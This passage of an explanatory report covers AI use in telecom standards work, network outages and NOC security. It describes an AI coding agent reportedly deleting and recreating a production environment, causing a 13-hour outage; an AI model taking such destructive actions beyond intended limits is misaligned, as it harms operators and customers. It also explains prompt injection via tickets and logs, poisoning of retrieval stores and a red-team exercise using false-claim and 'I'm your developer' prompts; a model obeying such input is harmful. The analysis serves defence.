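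Each 3GPP working group handles one part of the system, such as the radio signal. Before a meeting, which usually lasts about a week, member companies submit documents called contributions, which explain what they want the specification to require. Staron, Ström and colleagues (2024) studied this process with Ericsson in *Using generative AI to support standardization work*. The person leading the discussion reads the contributions and separates the points everyone accepts from those some companies reject or would accept only with a change, such as a different bandwidth. The group spends its time on the disputed points, and what it agrees by consensus becomes part of the standard.

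One meeting in May 2021 dealt with RedCap devices, cheap 5G equipment such as sensors and wearables that uses a narrower band of frequencies than a phone. The leader drew a proposal from the contributions that a cell may give ordinary phones a starting uplink band (the frequencies they send on) wider than a RedCap device can use. The contributions behind a one-sentence proposal like this were five to thirty pages each.

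Each Change Request to an existing specification is categorized as a correction, a new feature, a change to how a feature works, an editorial change, or a change that matches one in an earlier Release. The proposer marks the new wording as tracked changes in a Word file. *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 3GPP had approved more than 200,000 of these requests by March 2025. 3GPP's standards had grown from 59,258 pages in Release 8, the first for 4G, to 195,752 in Release 18.

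Companies often hold patents on the techniques they propose, and a standard that depends on a patent gives the patent's owner a claim on every manufacturer that implements it. Standards bodies therefore ask members to declare such patents early. At ITU-T, the standards arm of the United Nations' telecom agency, the chair asks at each meeting whether anyone knows of patents or copyrights needed to use the text. The meeting report records the question and any answers, according to ITU-T's *Working methods for study groups of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector* (2026). Patent holders state on a separate form whether they will license the patent. 3GPP's members follow the patent rules of the regional bodies that make it up, such as ETSI in Europe.

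### What delegates use models for

In *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026), Chong Feng, who takes part in several IETF working groups and is not a native English speaker, describes a typical routine for using an AI assistant. The assistant scans the mailing lists for relevant threads. Feng reads the original messages and forms an opinion, sometimes asking the assistant for the strongest opposing argument. The assistant then writes an English draft, which Feng corrects, often over several rounds, before sending it.

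3GPP delegates can use models to summarise contributions, compare companies' positions and draft text. Researchers have been building tools for this since at least 2023, when Bariah, Zou and colleagues, in *Understanding Telecom Language Through Large Language Models*, fine-tuned small models to identify which working group a meeting document belonged to. The best models were right 84.6% of the time. *MM-Telco* (2025) proposes models that process meeting recordings, write summaries and detect proposals that contradict or duplicate one another. Neither study measures how many delegates use such tools.

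### Comparing companies' positions

Staron and colleagues tested summaries and comparisons on the RedCap meeting. Their software summarised each section of the contributions with BART, a small open language model. It then turned the sections into embeddings and scored how similar each pair was, giving equal weight to headings and content. An expert who had not attended the meeting and a delegate who had led it judged the results.

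The expert rated ten summaries from 1 to 5. They averaged 4.2 for capturing the technical subject but only 2.7 for content. One summary left out the three options that were the main point of the contribution. Another missed its source's central argument, that cutting the bandwidth from 100 to 20 MHz would save power. A third mentioned the downlink (signals from the network to the device), which the original did not discuss. Summaries of longer texts were worse. The delegate also found quality uneven and wanted the summaries to list each company's proposals, which the model had treated like any other text.

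For the comparison, the researchers took the five most similar and the five least similar pairs of sections, then did the same for whole documents. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1.

| Pairs | Software | Expert | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections, most similar | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Sections, least similar | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Documents, most similar | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Documents, least similar | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.08 (two pairs only) |

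On sections, the software's scores had a correlation of 0.98 with those of both judges. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because pairs chosen from the two ends of a ranking almost always produce a high correlation. The delegate thought that even the best-matched sections were less than half alike, since one company often raised topics that the other did not. On whole documents, the correlation fell to 0.66 with the delegate and 0.49 with the expert.

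The test also measured shared subject matter, not agreement. Staron and colleagues point out that "accepting 20 MHz" and "not accepting 20 MHz" differ only slightly in wording, so a similarity score would probably put them close together despite their opposite meanings. The delegate still called the approach promising and expected it to save a lot of effort. The study covered one meeting, with one expert and one delegate, and its models are now far out of date, so it is mainly useful as a record of the kinds of mistakes to look for.

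### Drafting and reviewing Change Requests

Dong and colleagues tested later models on 200 approved Change Requests that had fixed security weaknesses. In one task, the model saw only the original clause and had to find the weakness. In another, it also received the experts' reasons and had to outline a revision. In a third, it saw the tracked changes and had to work out why the proposer had made them, as a reviewer would. GPT-4o graded the answers against the original requests. The table shows the average share of single attempts that GPT-4o accepted.

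| Task | GPT-4o (August 2024) | GPT-o3-mini (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Find the weakness | 8% | 45% |
| Outline a revision, given the reason | 88% | 93% |
| Explain a change | 44% | 66% |

Models could therefore help a delegate who already knows what is wrong with a clause, though an outline would still have to be turned into finished wording. Finding the weakness was much harder, but the score on that task rose more than fivefold between two models released five months apart, and today's models would probably do better still. The grading is approximate, and the eight doctoral students in network security who judged some of the answers often disagreed with one another.

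### Misreported positions and unchecked text

Suppose a company supports a 20 MHz limit on condition that phones in the same cell keep their wider channels. If a model's summary omits the condition, the discussion leader may list the limit as accepted by everyone. The company's delegate can object, but a small company's only delegate, covering several parallel sessions, might learn of the mistake only from the minutes.

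A model can also misstate the position of the person using it. Feng finds that drafts tend to hedge between positions instead of committing to one. In a negotiation, hedging can amount to a concession, because the other parties may respond to "we could accept 40 MHz" by asking for 40. Farrell and Feng also warn of drafts that are more confident or more agreeable than their author intended. The author can catch this only by comparing the draft with a position they formed beforehand.

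Proposed text may also look professional when nobody has checked its substance. Stephen Farrell, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, observes that people who write with AI tools seldom ask others to explain what they meant. He suspects that the tool picks a likely meaning and replies as if it were settled. The equivalent in a Change Request is a clause that relies on an outdated Release or changes a "should" to a "shall". Dong and colleagues note that equipment that follows a flawed clause inherits the flaw. Human drafters make such mistakes too, and 3GPP's main protection is that experts from rival companies read each other's proposals. This would protect less well if reviewers relied on the same models as the drafters.

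### More contributions than reviewers can read

A model can write a proposal in seconds, while an expert may need an hour to see what is wrong with it. Dong and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the time reviewers would need. Five attempts by GPT-o3-mini on each of the 200 clauses would yield 1,000 proposed weaknesses. About 445 would be acceptable, but many would be repeats, and together they would cover about 128 of the clauses. At ten minutes each, reading all 1,000 would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks.

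The yield would be much lower in practice, because every clause in this test had a known weakness. If only one clause in 20 had a weakness and the model proposed something for every clause, about 2% of the proposals would be worth reading. Dong and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model that found the weaknesses behind all 30 known attacks they tried, but they gave it the relevant clauses and ten attempts at each. They conclude that unverified proposals "risk overwhelming analysts instead of aiding them".

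Readers can protect themselves by ignoring anything that looks machine-written. Farrell considers this the only rational response to messages that seem to be mostly AI output, though he accepts that it won't work if they become common. Ignoring these messages also penalises people who use AI tools carefully, because their messages look much the same.

### Copyright and unpublished inventions

A company that submits a contribution to ITU-T acknowledges that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody else's copyright restricts use of the text. An author who wrote the text can usually judge this, but one who had a model write it has no practical way to find out whether a passage closely follows someone else's work. Countries also differ on whether anyone owns machine-generated text.

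The Wireless Innovation Forum is an industry group that works on radio and spectrum sharing. Under its *Policy on Notification Concerning AI Generated Content* (2023), the chair opens each technical meeting with the usual call for patents, then reminds participants that the Forum's intellectual property rules also cover contributions with AI-generated content. Contributors remain responsible for their text, but the reminder doesn't help them find out whether that text contains someone else's intellectual property.

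Inventions need protection before a company submits a contribution. In many countries, an inventor who makes an idea public before applying for a patent loses the right to one, although some, including the United States, allow a grace period. 3GPP puts contributions on a public server, so companies have good reason to file first. A delegate who pastes an unfiled idea into a chatbot to improve the English has sent it to an outside company. Whether a court would treat this as publication depends largely on the service's terms, and the delegate's employer would be in a weaker position if the provider could reuse the text. Where a model runs and on what terms therefore matters to delegates as well as network staff.

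### ISO and IEC's three classes of tool

ISO, which covers most industries, and IEC, which covers electrical technology, have written the most detailed rules among the bodies discussed here. These rules don't bind 3GPP, but they show how a standards body can handle the same risks. In March 2025, ISO told its committees not to use text or images from generative AI in any ISO content. Experts could use ChatGPT for background research and DeepL to translate outside documents, but could not put a draft standard into either. ISO did not yet offer licensed tools of its own. It also advised against relying on an employer's licence, because its rights might not extend to ISO.

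Version 2.0 of IEC and ISO's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the two bodies issued in June 2026, replaces the flat ban with a conditional one. Committees may use generated text and images, within the limits below, if the tool comes from one of the two secretariats or from a national member body. ANSI, the US member, presents the change in *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) as a way to gain efficiency while protecting trust in the process.

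| Use | Individual tools | Tools licensed by a national member | Tools licensed by ISO or IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and brainstorming | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drafting emails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recording, translating or transcribing meetings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Editing a draft standard for clarity | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Making or editing charts of research data in a draft | No | Maybe | Yes |
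| Translating a draft to understand it | No | Maybe | Yes |

"Maybe" means the answer may depend on trials by the member bodies. A national member that licenses a tool must check that the supplier handles confidential material securely and won't train models on what users type. A committee's secretary or manager may record a meeting only if all participants know about it from the start and nobody objects, and any participant can have the recording switched off while they speak. Experts may not use AI as a substitute for attending, taking part or making decisions.

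The IEC and ISO guidance classifies tools by who obtained them, not by where the data goes. An open model that an expert runs on a laptop sends nothing to an outside company, but the guidance lists open-source tools as individual tools, alongside free chatbots. A system that a delegate's employer has licensed appears to fall in the same class. This classification is simple to apply, but it rules out some of the safest options for confidential text. The guidance includes transparency among its principles but doesn't require experts to tell a committee which passages a model wrote.

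### The IETF's dispute over "AI slop"

The IETF, whose protocols mobile networks also use, has argued mainly about whether authors should disclose their use of AI. In February 2026 its general mailing list had a thread titled *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*, "slop" being slang for low-quality machine-written material. One participant, Bob Hinden, favoured compulsory disclosure for Internet-Drafts, the IETF's working documents, but not for emails. John Levine replied that people who wrote the worst drafts would lie, either because their English was too poor to understand the rule or because an employer paid a bonus for publication.

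Carpenter (2026), a long-standing IETF participant, answered that a tick-box on the submission form would still do no harm. He suggested asking whether the authors had used AI and, if so, whether they had personally verified its output. The second question is more useful because an author who had not checked would have to admit it or make a false statement. In May he updated a formal proposal, *Guidelines for Ethics of RFC Authorship* (2026), which covers disclosing AI use in RFCs, the IETF's published documents. The bodies that issue RFCs could adopt these guidelines or write their own.

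Farrell and Feng's draft, last revised in August, covers emails, slides and online comments, not the text of standards. It grew out of an exchange in which Feng described using AI to express ideas and Farrell stopped reading because the messages looked machine-written. Feng argues that the tools let people who think in another language take part on more equal terms. Farrell accepts that translation could open the IETF to many capable engineers, but he wants to know that he is talking to a person. They disagree on whether it would be good or bad if AI-assisted messages became impossible to recognise.

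Others on the list objected to almost every remedy. Some thought a ban would fail and that new participants wouldn't know about it. One compared compulsory disclosure to cookie banners, which are so common that people ignore them. Another view was that senders are wholly responsible for what they send and risk their reputation. In a draft with no official standing, Farrell and Feng tentatively recommend that authors form a position before using AI, check that the text still expresses it, and be open about how they work. They are more confident that the IETF needs guidelines of some kind.

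APNIC's *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026), a blog post from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes opinion at the IETF as shifting over about two years from a strong presumption against AI, to a view that nobody could prevent it, and then to suggestions that careful use might be a net benefit. The post favours disclosure of AI use because readers can then decide whether to engage.

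The case for requiring disclosure is stronger than the case for a ban. A ban would fall hardest on honest participants who need help with English, and nobody can reliably detect those who would ignore it. A disclosure rule has the same enforcement problem but would burden honest authors less, provided that readers don't stop reading a contribution because its author disclosed using a model. Neither rule would do much about the volume of text, which limits on the length or number of contributions would address directly, whether or not a model wrote them.

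### Bodies without a visible rule

ITU-T's draft revision of Recommendation A.1, which sets out its working methods, has no clause on AI tools. Its advisory group considered the draft in January 2026. The existing duties on copyright, patents and deadlines apply to a contribution however its author wrote it, and rapporteurs, who lead work on a topic, are responsible for the quality of their texts. The hidden descriptions of images in the draft's file include a warning in French that AI-generated content may be incorrect, the kind of label that office software adds automatically. A strict disclosure rule could become meaningless if it covered such automatic uses of AI.

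ETSI (2026) published version 53 of its Directives on 1 September. No chapter heading in the rules of procedure, patent guide, codes of conduct or technical working procedures refers to AI tools. A rule on AI tools could still appear under another heading or in the separate guidelines that support the Directives.

3GPP sets out its working methods in its report TR 21.900. Dong and colleagues cite the report when they describe the Change Request procedure, and their description includes no rule on AI tools. This is weak evidence that no such rule exists, because they were studying the content of the requests.

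### Specifications that software can check

3GPP is studying how to replace or improve its Word specification files for 6G. An early draft of the study from August 2025, *TR 21.802* (2025), had no formal approval. 3G4G's *3GPP Study on Modernization of Specification Format and Procedures for 6G (6GSM)* (2026), a blog's account of the later work, lists the current problems. Editors merge approved Change Requests by hand, which delays new versions. Conflicts between requests that alter the same section are hard to spot. Files of hundreds or thousands of pages open slowly, and software has to separate the text from images and other embedded objects before it can analyse anything.

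The options include stricter rules for Word files and plain-text formats such as Markdown and AsciiDoc, which mark headings and tables with ordinary characters. 3GPP could keep such files in Git, a system that programmers use to record every change and who made it. It could also store some definitions as structured data. The bandwidth limit for a RedCap device might then look like this invented entry:

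```yaml
device_type: RedCap
max_bandwidth_MHz: 20
defined_in: clause 4.2
```

If a company proposed changing 20 to 40, a program could confirm that clause 4.2 exists, list every other specification that uses the value, and warn if another request edits the same line. It could also reject a request with a missing reference before any delegate read it. With Word files, people do much of this work. The study had not chosen a format by March 2026, and any change has to suit delegates who are used to editing a document together on a shared screen.

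These checks would catch numbers that contradict each other, but not a number that contradicts what the companies agreed. They would also do little against a flood of proposals, because a model that can run the checker can correct a request's formatting until it passes. A cleaner format would also help models read specifications, and so produce plausible Change Requests more easily.

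## How mistakes and hostile inputs become outages

An overlapping address pool or a misread clause harms subscribers only once it reaches live equipment. Operators and regulators know a good deal about what happens next, because people were making configuration mistakes long before language models existed. In one of the worst recent cases, a single bad change caused an outage at the US operator AT&T in February 2024.

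### The AT&T outage of 22 February 2024

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, reconstructed that night's events from AT&T's filings and interviews with the company's staff. The times below, in US Central Time, come from the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:42 am | An employee puts a new, misconfigured network element into service |
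| 2:45 am | The network disconnects every device from voice and 5G data |
| Nearly two hours later | Staff finish rolling back the change |
| 5:00 am | The infrastructure of FirstNet, AT&T's network for emergency services, works again |
| 5:53 am | AT&T starts to notify FirstNet customers |
| 7:05 am | AT&T makes its first public statement |
| 12:30 pm | Device registrations return to normal, but some calls still fail |
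| 2:10 pm | AT&T announces that all affected customers have service |

The employee was adding capacity during a routine maintenance window. The new element's settings were wrong, and downstream equipment passed the error on instead of containing it. The network then entered "protect mode", an automatic defence that cuts connections to keep a fault from spreading. This disconnected the towers from the systems that handle voice and 5G data, so all of AT&T's mobile users lost service.

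The AT&T outage affected more than 125 million devices in all 50 states and blocked over 92 million voice calls. More than 25,000 calls to 911, the US emergency number, failed. Usually, a phone that can't register drops into SOS mode and can still make emergency calls over any available network. That helped AT&T customers whose phones found another operator's tower, but phones that attached to an AT&T tower couldn't reach 911 because the voice service behind it was down.

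The FCC blamed AT&T's procedures as well as the employee. AT&T's rules required a colleague to review the configuration, and nobody did. A second employee then loaded the unapproved change, and no control stopped them. Laboratory tests had missed the problem, which can happen even when staff follow the procedure. Cisco describes a routine change at the Swiss operator Swisscom that passed every standard lab test and still disrupted service. The FCC also found that a suitable control on the next element in AT&T's network would have prevented the outage. AT&T searched its network for other elements without that control and fixed them within 48 hours.

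The FCC's November 2024 notice *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* lists the industry practices that could have prevented or limited the outage. All of them had existed for almost a decade or longer.

### Why recovery took longer than the rollback

Removing the bad element took under two hours, but restoring full service took at least twelve. A rollback restores the equipment's settings but not the millions of separate connections the equipment was maintaining when it failed.

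Before a phone can make a call, it has to register with the core network, which checks the subscriber's details and records where the phone is. Phones normally do this at different times. When AT&T's network came out of protect mode, every phone tried to register at once, and the requests far exceeded what the registration systems could handle.

A made-up capacity shows the scale of the problem. If a network can complete 10,000 registrations a second, 125 million phones need

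125,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 12,500 seconds, or about three and a half hours,

even if every attempt succeeds the first time. In practice, phones that wait too long give up and try again, so the system spends some of its capacity on requests that nobody is waiting for any more. If half of the capacity goes to waste in this way, the queue takes seven hours to clear.

AT&T's engineers shut off access to congested systems and restarted some of them to clear the backlog. Most subscribers had service again by early morning, but some 911 calls kept failing into the afternoon, long after the faulty element was gone. The FCC concluded that registration systems with more capacity would have shortened the outage.

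Automatic rollback, which suppliers often present as what makes it acceptable for software to change a network, is a good safeguard for a base station's antenna settings but a much weaker one for the core. Few phones depend on one station's antenna settings, and the affected phones can usually use a neighbouring cell. In the core, a few minutes of bad configuration can cause hours of congestion.

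### What an agent changes

An agent could make the same mistake as AT&T's employee. Its speed, its permissions and the number of changes it makes could each make the result worse.

AT&T's outage began three minutes after the change. With the same delay, an agent that checked the measurements after one minute, saw nothing unusual and moved on could make two more changes before the first one brought the network down. Staff would then have three possible causes to investigate instead of one. Agents also act when alarms arrive, which may be at midday instead of in a maintenance window. The window did little for AT&T's customers, though, because the recovery ran through the morning.

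An agent's speed can also help. An agent that compared the start of the outage with the log of recent changes could have pointed to the 2:42 change almost immediately, which would probably have cut much of the two hours before AT&T's rollback. It wouldn't have shortened the rest of the outage, because all the phones had already lost their registrations by 2:45.

The number of changes matters because rare failures add up. BT makes about 11,000 changes a week, or 572,000 a year. If one change in a million caused a major outage, BT would have one about every 21 months. If agents made it easy to change the network ten times as often, and the failure rate stayed the same, BT would have nearly six a year. Each change would have to be ten times safer to keep the number of outages from rising.

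Review also gets harder. At five minutes a change, checking 11,000 changes a week takes about 920 hours, the work of 23 full-time engineers. Checking 110,000 would take 230 engineers. An operator is unlikely to hire that many, so it would have to review less carefully, review only some changes, or leave most of the work to software. An opinion column in Fierce Network, *Is four nines the new five nines?*, argues that operators' engineering teams are already falling behind the pace of software change.

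An engineer who misunderstands a setting usually misconfigures only the equipment they are working on, but an agent with the same misunderstanding may misconfigure every similar device in the network within the same hour.

Permissions are the least visible of the three. Many agents work through an engineer's account or a role that staff have set up, and can do whatever the account allows. Companies often give experienced engineers broad rights and trust them to leave most of those rights unused. An engineer who is able to delete a subscriber database may never consider doing so to clear an alarm. A model with the same access may do it unless someone has written down the restriction or, better, removed the permission.

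### The Kiro incident

A disruption at Amazon's cloud business AWS in December 2025 shows how this can happen. The fault affected a cloud service, not a phone network, but it is relevant to telecom because telecom operators increasingly run their core networks as cloud software, and engineers maintain both kinds of system with similar tools.

The first account came from Amazon employees who spoke to the Financial Times. According to GeekWire's summary, four people described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system, and the agent decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee called the company's AI-related outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without stepping in.

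Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". The event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, and only in one region. Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026) identifies the region as one of the company's two in mainland China. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the event. The company said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

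The two accounts mostly fit together. Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, but Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon told reporters the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". The access settings explain why the deletion was possible, and the employees' account explains why it happened. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment, but neither side offers evidence on how often a person would have chosen to, which would be more useful for an operator to know.

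Both sides also have a stake in the dispute. Amazon sells AI agents, and the employees were speaking anonymously about tools the company was pressing them to use. The two sides disagree outright about a second incident. According to The Decoder, the newspaper's sources linked it to Q Developer, another of Amazon's AI tools, but an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

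Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production systems. After its own outage, AT&T similarly required confirmation that reviews had taken place before maintenance could start.

Engineers design cloud software to let them replace a failed copy with a new one, so deleting and recreating a component is often a sensible repair. A 5G core consists of similar software, but some of its components hold records of which phones are connected. An agent that recreated one of those components without preserving the records could force the phones to register again, and a large enough deletion would produce a queue like AT&T's.

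### Advice from an old page

An assistant that can only give advice can also contribute to an outage. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. Amazon says that AI tools played a part in only one of the four, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that its systems then let the engineer's error spread further than it should have.

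The phone engineer in the section on standards made the same mistake when she relied on an answer from an old Release. A NOC assistant that searches old operating instructions could mislead an operator in the same way. Giving the assistant read-only access doesn't prevent this, because the person who acts on its advice has the permissions it lacks.

### Why attribution is hard

As of early December 2026, no operator or regulator has publicly blamed a language model for a telecom outage. This is only weak evidence that no model has contributed to one, because operators disclose little about the causes of outages.

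Verizon's outage of 14 January 2026 is typical in how little the public learned about its cause. It lasted at least ten hours and affected millions of customers, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information* (2026). Six days later, Verizon attributed it to "a software issue", with no sign of a cyberattack, as Broadband Breakfast's *Verizon Says Major Outage Caused by 'Software Issue'* (2026) reports. That phrase could cover a supplier's bug, an engineer's typing error or a script written by a chatbot. The FCC asked the public about emergency calls and Verizon's communication with customers, not about the cause. Operators file outage reports with the FCC, but the regulator presumes them confidential.

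Even a detailed investigation might miss a model's involvement. If the AT&T employee had copied the faulty settings from a chatbot, the log would still have shown an employee loading a bad configuration, and investigators might have had no reason to ask where the settings came from. Companies may also be reluctant to record a model's role. At Amazon, a document for a meeting about the March incidents originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of failures, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times report that Roytburg describes.

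It is just as easy to make the opposite error and blame AI without evidence. In mid-November 2026, a series of failures hit the United States. Newsday's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) lists Microsoft's Outlook, air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines among them. Telecom analyst Vish Nandlall counted eight in *Eight outages in six days* (2026). The air traffic failure grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled about 12,000 flights that day.

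Markwayne Mullin, the US Homeland Security Secretary, suggested on television that AI systems that write and change code might be responsible for outages. *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Mullin attributed the idea to an unnamed technology expert. Mullin offered no evidence from any of the incidents.

The explanations from the organisations themselves, collected by Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, don't mention AI.

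| Organisation | Cause it gave |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug that delayed transactions with other banks |
| United Airlines | A technology problem |
| Federal Aviation Administration | A flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment |
| Microsoft | A months-old bug, more traffic than usual and reduced server capacity |

Two of these resemble the AT&T outage. At Microsoft, traffic overwhelmed the servers as they tried to recover, much as phones overwhelmed AT&T's registration systems. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that such cascading failures have happened for decades and have nothing to do with AI writing or shipping code. Her argument is stronger on how the failures grew than on what started them, because any bad change can start a cascade, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

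The apparent wave of outages may also be partly coincidence. Downdetector, which collects fault reports from users, received nearly 6 million from the United States in the seven days to 16 November, the most in a year. But it had recorded three major outages over the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, pointed out that people tend to see patterns in coincidences.

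AI may still have contributed indirectly. Walker reports that organisations are rushing to update old software because AI models have become so good at finding weaknesses in it, and that rushed updates themselves cause outages. Engineers using AI also write code faster than reviewers can check it. "We're cutting out the cross checks, we're cutting out the tests," said David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, describing the pressure to run complex systems faster and more cheaply. Nissen (2026) notes in *Is it AI?* that the public has little to go on without more detail from the companies.

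An AI tool's involvement in a failed change doesn't show that the tool caused the failure. Suppose an operator makes 100,000 changes, 30,000 of them with help from a model, and ten changes cause outages. If the model added no risk, about three of the ten would involve it by chance. If six did, the failure rate would be one in 5,000 for changes made with the model's help and one in 17,500 for the others. That would be a reason to worry, though ten outages is a small sample and the model may have been used for harder changes. Operators could make this comparison if they recorded whether a model helped with each change.

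### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

So far, nobody has meant any harm. But an assistant also reads text that outsiders can influence, and some of them may be hostile.

Prompt injection is text placed in material that a model reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart. A person who came across an order to ignore the manager in the middle of a customer's complaint would find it odd, but a model may follow it.

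In a NOC, many texts could carry a hostile instruction. Customers write trouble ticket descriptions, suppliers write manuals, and anyone can publish a web page. Logs record the names that customers' devices report and whatever people type when they try to log in. Conventional monitoring software treats these texts as data, so strange wording in a log usually has no effect, but it may affect a diagnosis when a language model reads the log.

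The harm an attacker can do depends on the agent's tools. An injected instruction might make a read-only assistant overlook an alarm or reveal part of the network's configuration in a reply. If the agent can also close tickets, a real fault may disappear from the queue. An agent that can write configuration might change the network, and the log would attribute the change to an authorised account.

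Bose and Adyapak (2026) review these risks for the equipment maker Ericsson in *A Survey of Security, Privacy, and Ethics of Large Language Models*. They link network logs with prompt injection and with queries that expose configurations, using a fault-diagnosis chatbot as the example. They also call for tests of how models respond to spoofed tickets, because most research on language model security isn't specific to telecom.

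Bose and Adyapak also warn about agents that work together. A compromised agent could direct others to fetch sensitive logs or alter workflows, and they would have little reason to distrust its requests. For example, a planted instruction could spread from one part of the network to another through the findings that BT's diagnostic agents exchange. The survey describes the industry's defences as immature and reports that operators don't consistently use even well-known methods such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. It draws on published work and doesn't report a successful attack on an operator, so it describes how an attack could happen more than how likely one is.

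An attacker may be able to mislead an agent with false information alone, without giving it instructions. For example, someone could announce a fake concert to mislead RAN Guardian, Deutsche Telekom's agent, which looks for events on public web pages. The damage would probably be small, because the system also checks the load on the antennas, which a fake concert wouldn't increase. Deutsche Telekom hasn't explained how it verifies event information. Measurements from the operator's own equipment are much harder for an outsider to fake than a web page, so an agent that checks web pages against those measurements is safer than one that acts on the pages alone. No attack of this kind on RAN Guardian is publicly known.

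The vague tickets in FaulT-Bench often led agents to report faults that didn't exist, even though the tickets contained no hidden instructions. An attacker could use such tickets to waste a NOC's time during a real attack elsewhere.

### Poisoned documents

A poisoned document can affect every investigation that retrieves it, whereas an injected ticket usually affects only one. Document poisoning means putting false or hostile text, such as an altered supplier manual or a fake incident report, into the collection that a RAG system searches. The term also covers tampering with the data used to train or fine-tune a model, which is harder to trace because the answer doesn't identify a particular document as its source.

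RAG software selects passages by how well they match the question, not by whether they are true, so a false passage that closely matches a common fault can rank above a correct one with different wording. The assistant may then cite the false passage. Checking citations helps engineers catch hallucinated advice, but here the engineer will find that the document does contain the advice.

Operators can also poison their own collections by accident. Amazon's outdated wiki misled an engineer without any attacker. BT's agents search a store of earlier staff-confirmed diagnoses. If a tired engineer confirms a wrong diagnosis, it becomes evidence for the next one, and each repetition makes the error look better supported. The same effect would help an attacker who got a false diagnosis into such a store.

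### Trying to mislead TelecomGPT

The most specific public test of whether people can mislead a telecom model took place at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in 2025. GSMA, Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi and the company Datumo invited about 40 people, including developers, regulators and telecom executives, to attack the university's model, TelecomGPT. Bariah describes the results for the university in *Building Trust in Telecom AI*.

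The test used 25 prompts designed to make the model agree with false statements. One placed Wi-Fi 6 in the 3.5 GHz band, which many countries use for 5G. Wi-Fi 6 uses the 2.4 and 5 GHz bands. An engineer who believed the false statement might look for a Wi-Fi router when a neighbouring 5G cell was causing the interference. Bariah warns that an engineer who relied on false spectrum information could misconfigure a live network.

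| Type of false claim | Share of successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Other, often loosely worded claims | 43.5% |
| Historical dates and milestones | 20.5% |
| Frequencies | 19.4% |
| Performance | 13.3% |
| Claims of authority over the model | 2.5% |

These are shares of the attacks that worked, and Bariah doesn't give the number of attempts, so they don't show how often attacks on TelecomGPT succeeded. She describes prompts such as "I'm your developer" as powerful, but they account for only one success in 40. Perhaps few participants tried them, or the organisers counted prompts that combined an authority claim with a false frequency under frequencies.

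Models were more likely to accept false statements that contained real telecom terms and were close to the truth, and they tended to agree with absolute statements made in a confident tone. The agents in FaulT-Bench, which could test claims on the network, were mostly not swayed by a confident tone. Bariah's first recommendation is to have models check important facts against retrieved documents, which would help as long as the documents are sound.

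The exercise tested prompts that people typed directly to a model, not instructions hidden in a log or manual, and TelecomGPT has changed since. The newer TelecomGPT-R1 leads the mobile industry's leaderboard, but a high score doesn't show how a model responds to a ticket written to make it fail.

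## Open and closed models under confidentiality rules

A model needs the details of a network fault to diagnose it, and some of those details are confidential. If the model runs on another company's servers, the operator discloses them to that company whenever it includes them in a prompt. Operators can avoid this by running an open model themselves, but then they have to pay for it, maintain it and accept its weaknesses.

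### What an operator may not freely send outside

| Material | Example in a fault ticket | What restricts it |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriber identities | A name, a phone number, the ID on a SIM card | Data protection law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act |
| Locations and call records | The cells a phone used, and when | The same laws, plus the ePrivacy Directive in the EU and section 222 of the Communications Act in the US |
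| Topology | Which base stations depend on which router | Telecom security law, and contracts with customers such as banks and emergency services |
| Security settings | A router's filter rules, an administrator's password | Telecom security law and the operator's own security policy |
| Supplier manuals | The page that explains an alarm code | Copyright, and the supplier's licence or non-disclosure agreement |

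Most of these rules allow disclosure under certain conditions. The GDPR lets an operator pass personal data to a company that processes it on the operator's behalf, but only if a contract limits what the company does with the data. It also restricts transfers outside the EU. The ePrivacy Directive is stricter about records of who called whom. Operators must erase or anonymise these records once they no longer need them to carry the call, except when keeping them for certain uses such as billing.

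Bose and Adyapak argue that telecom data is riskier than health or financial data because it continuously records both a person's movements and their contacts. They also note that rules differ by region, so an operator in both Germany and India may need a separate arrangement in each.

A supplier's non-disclosure agreement typically lets the operator's employees, and sometimes contractors who accept the same duties, use a manual. An AI provider does not belong to either group unless the operator arranges it, so an engineer who pastes one page into a public chatbot may breach the agreement even if nobody else sees the page. An operator with several suppliers has to check each supplier's agreement.

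### Four ways to run a model

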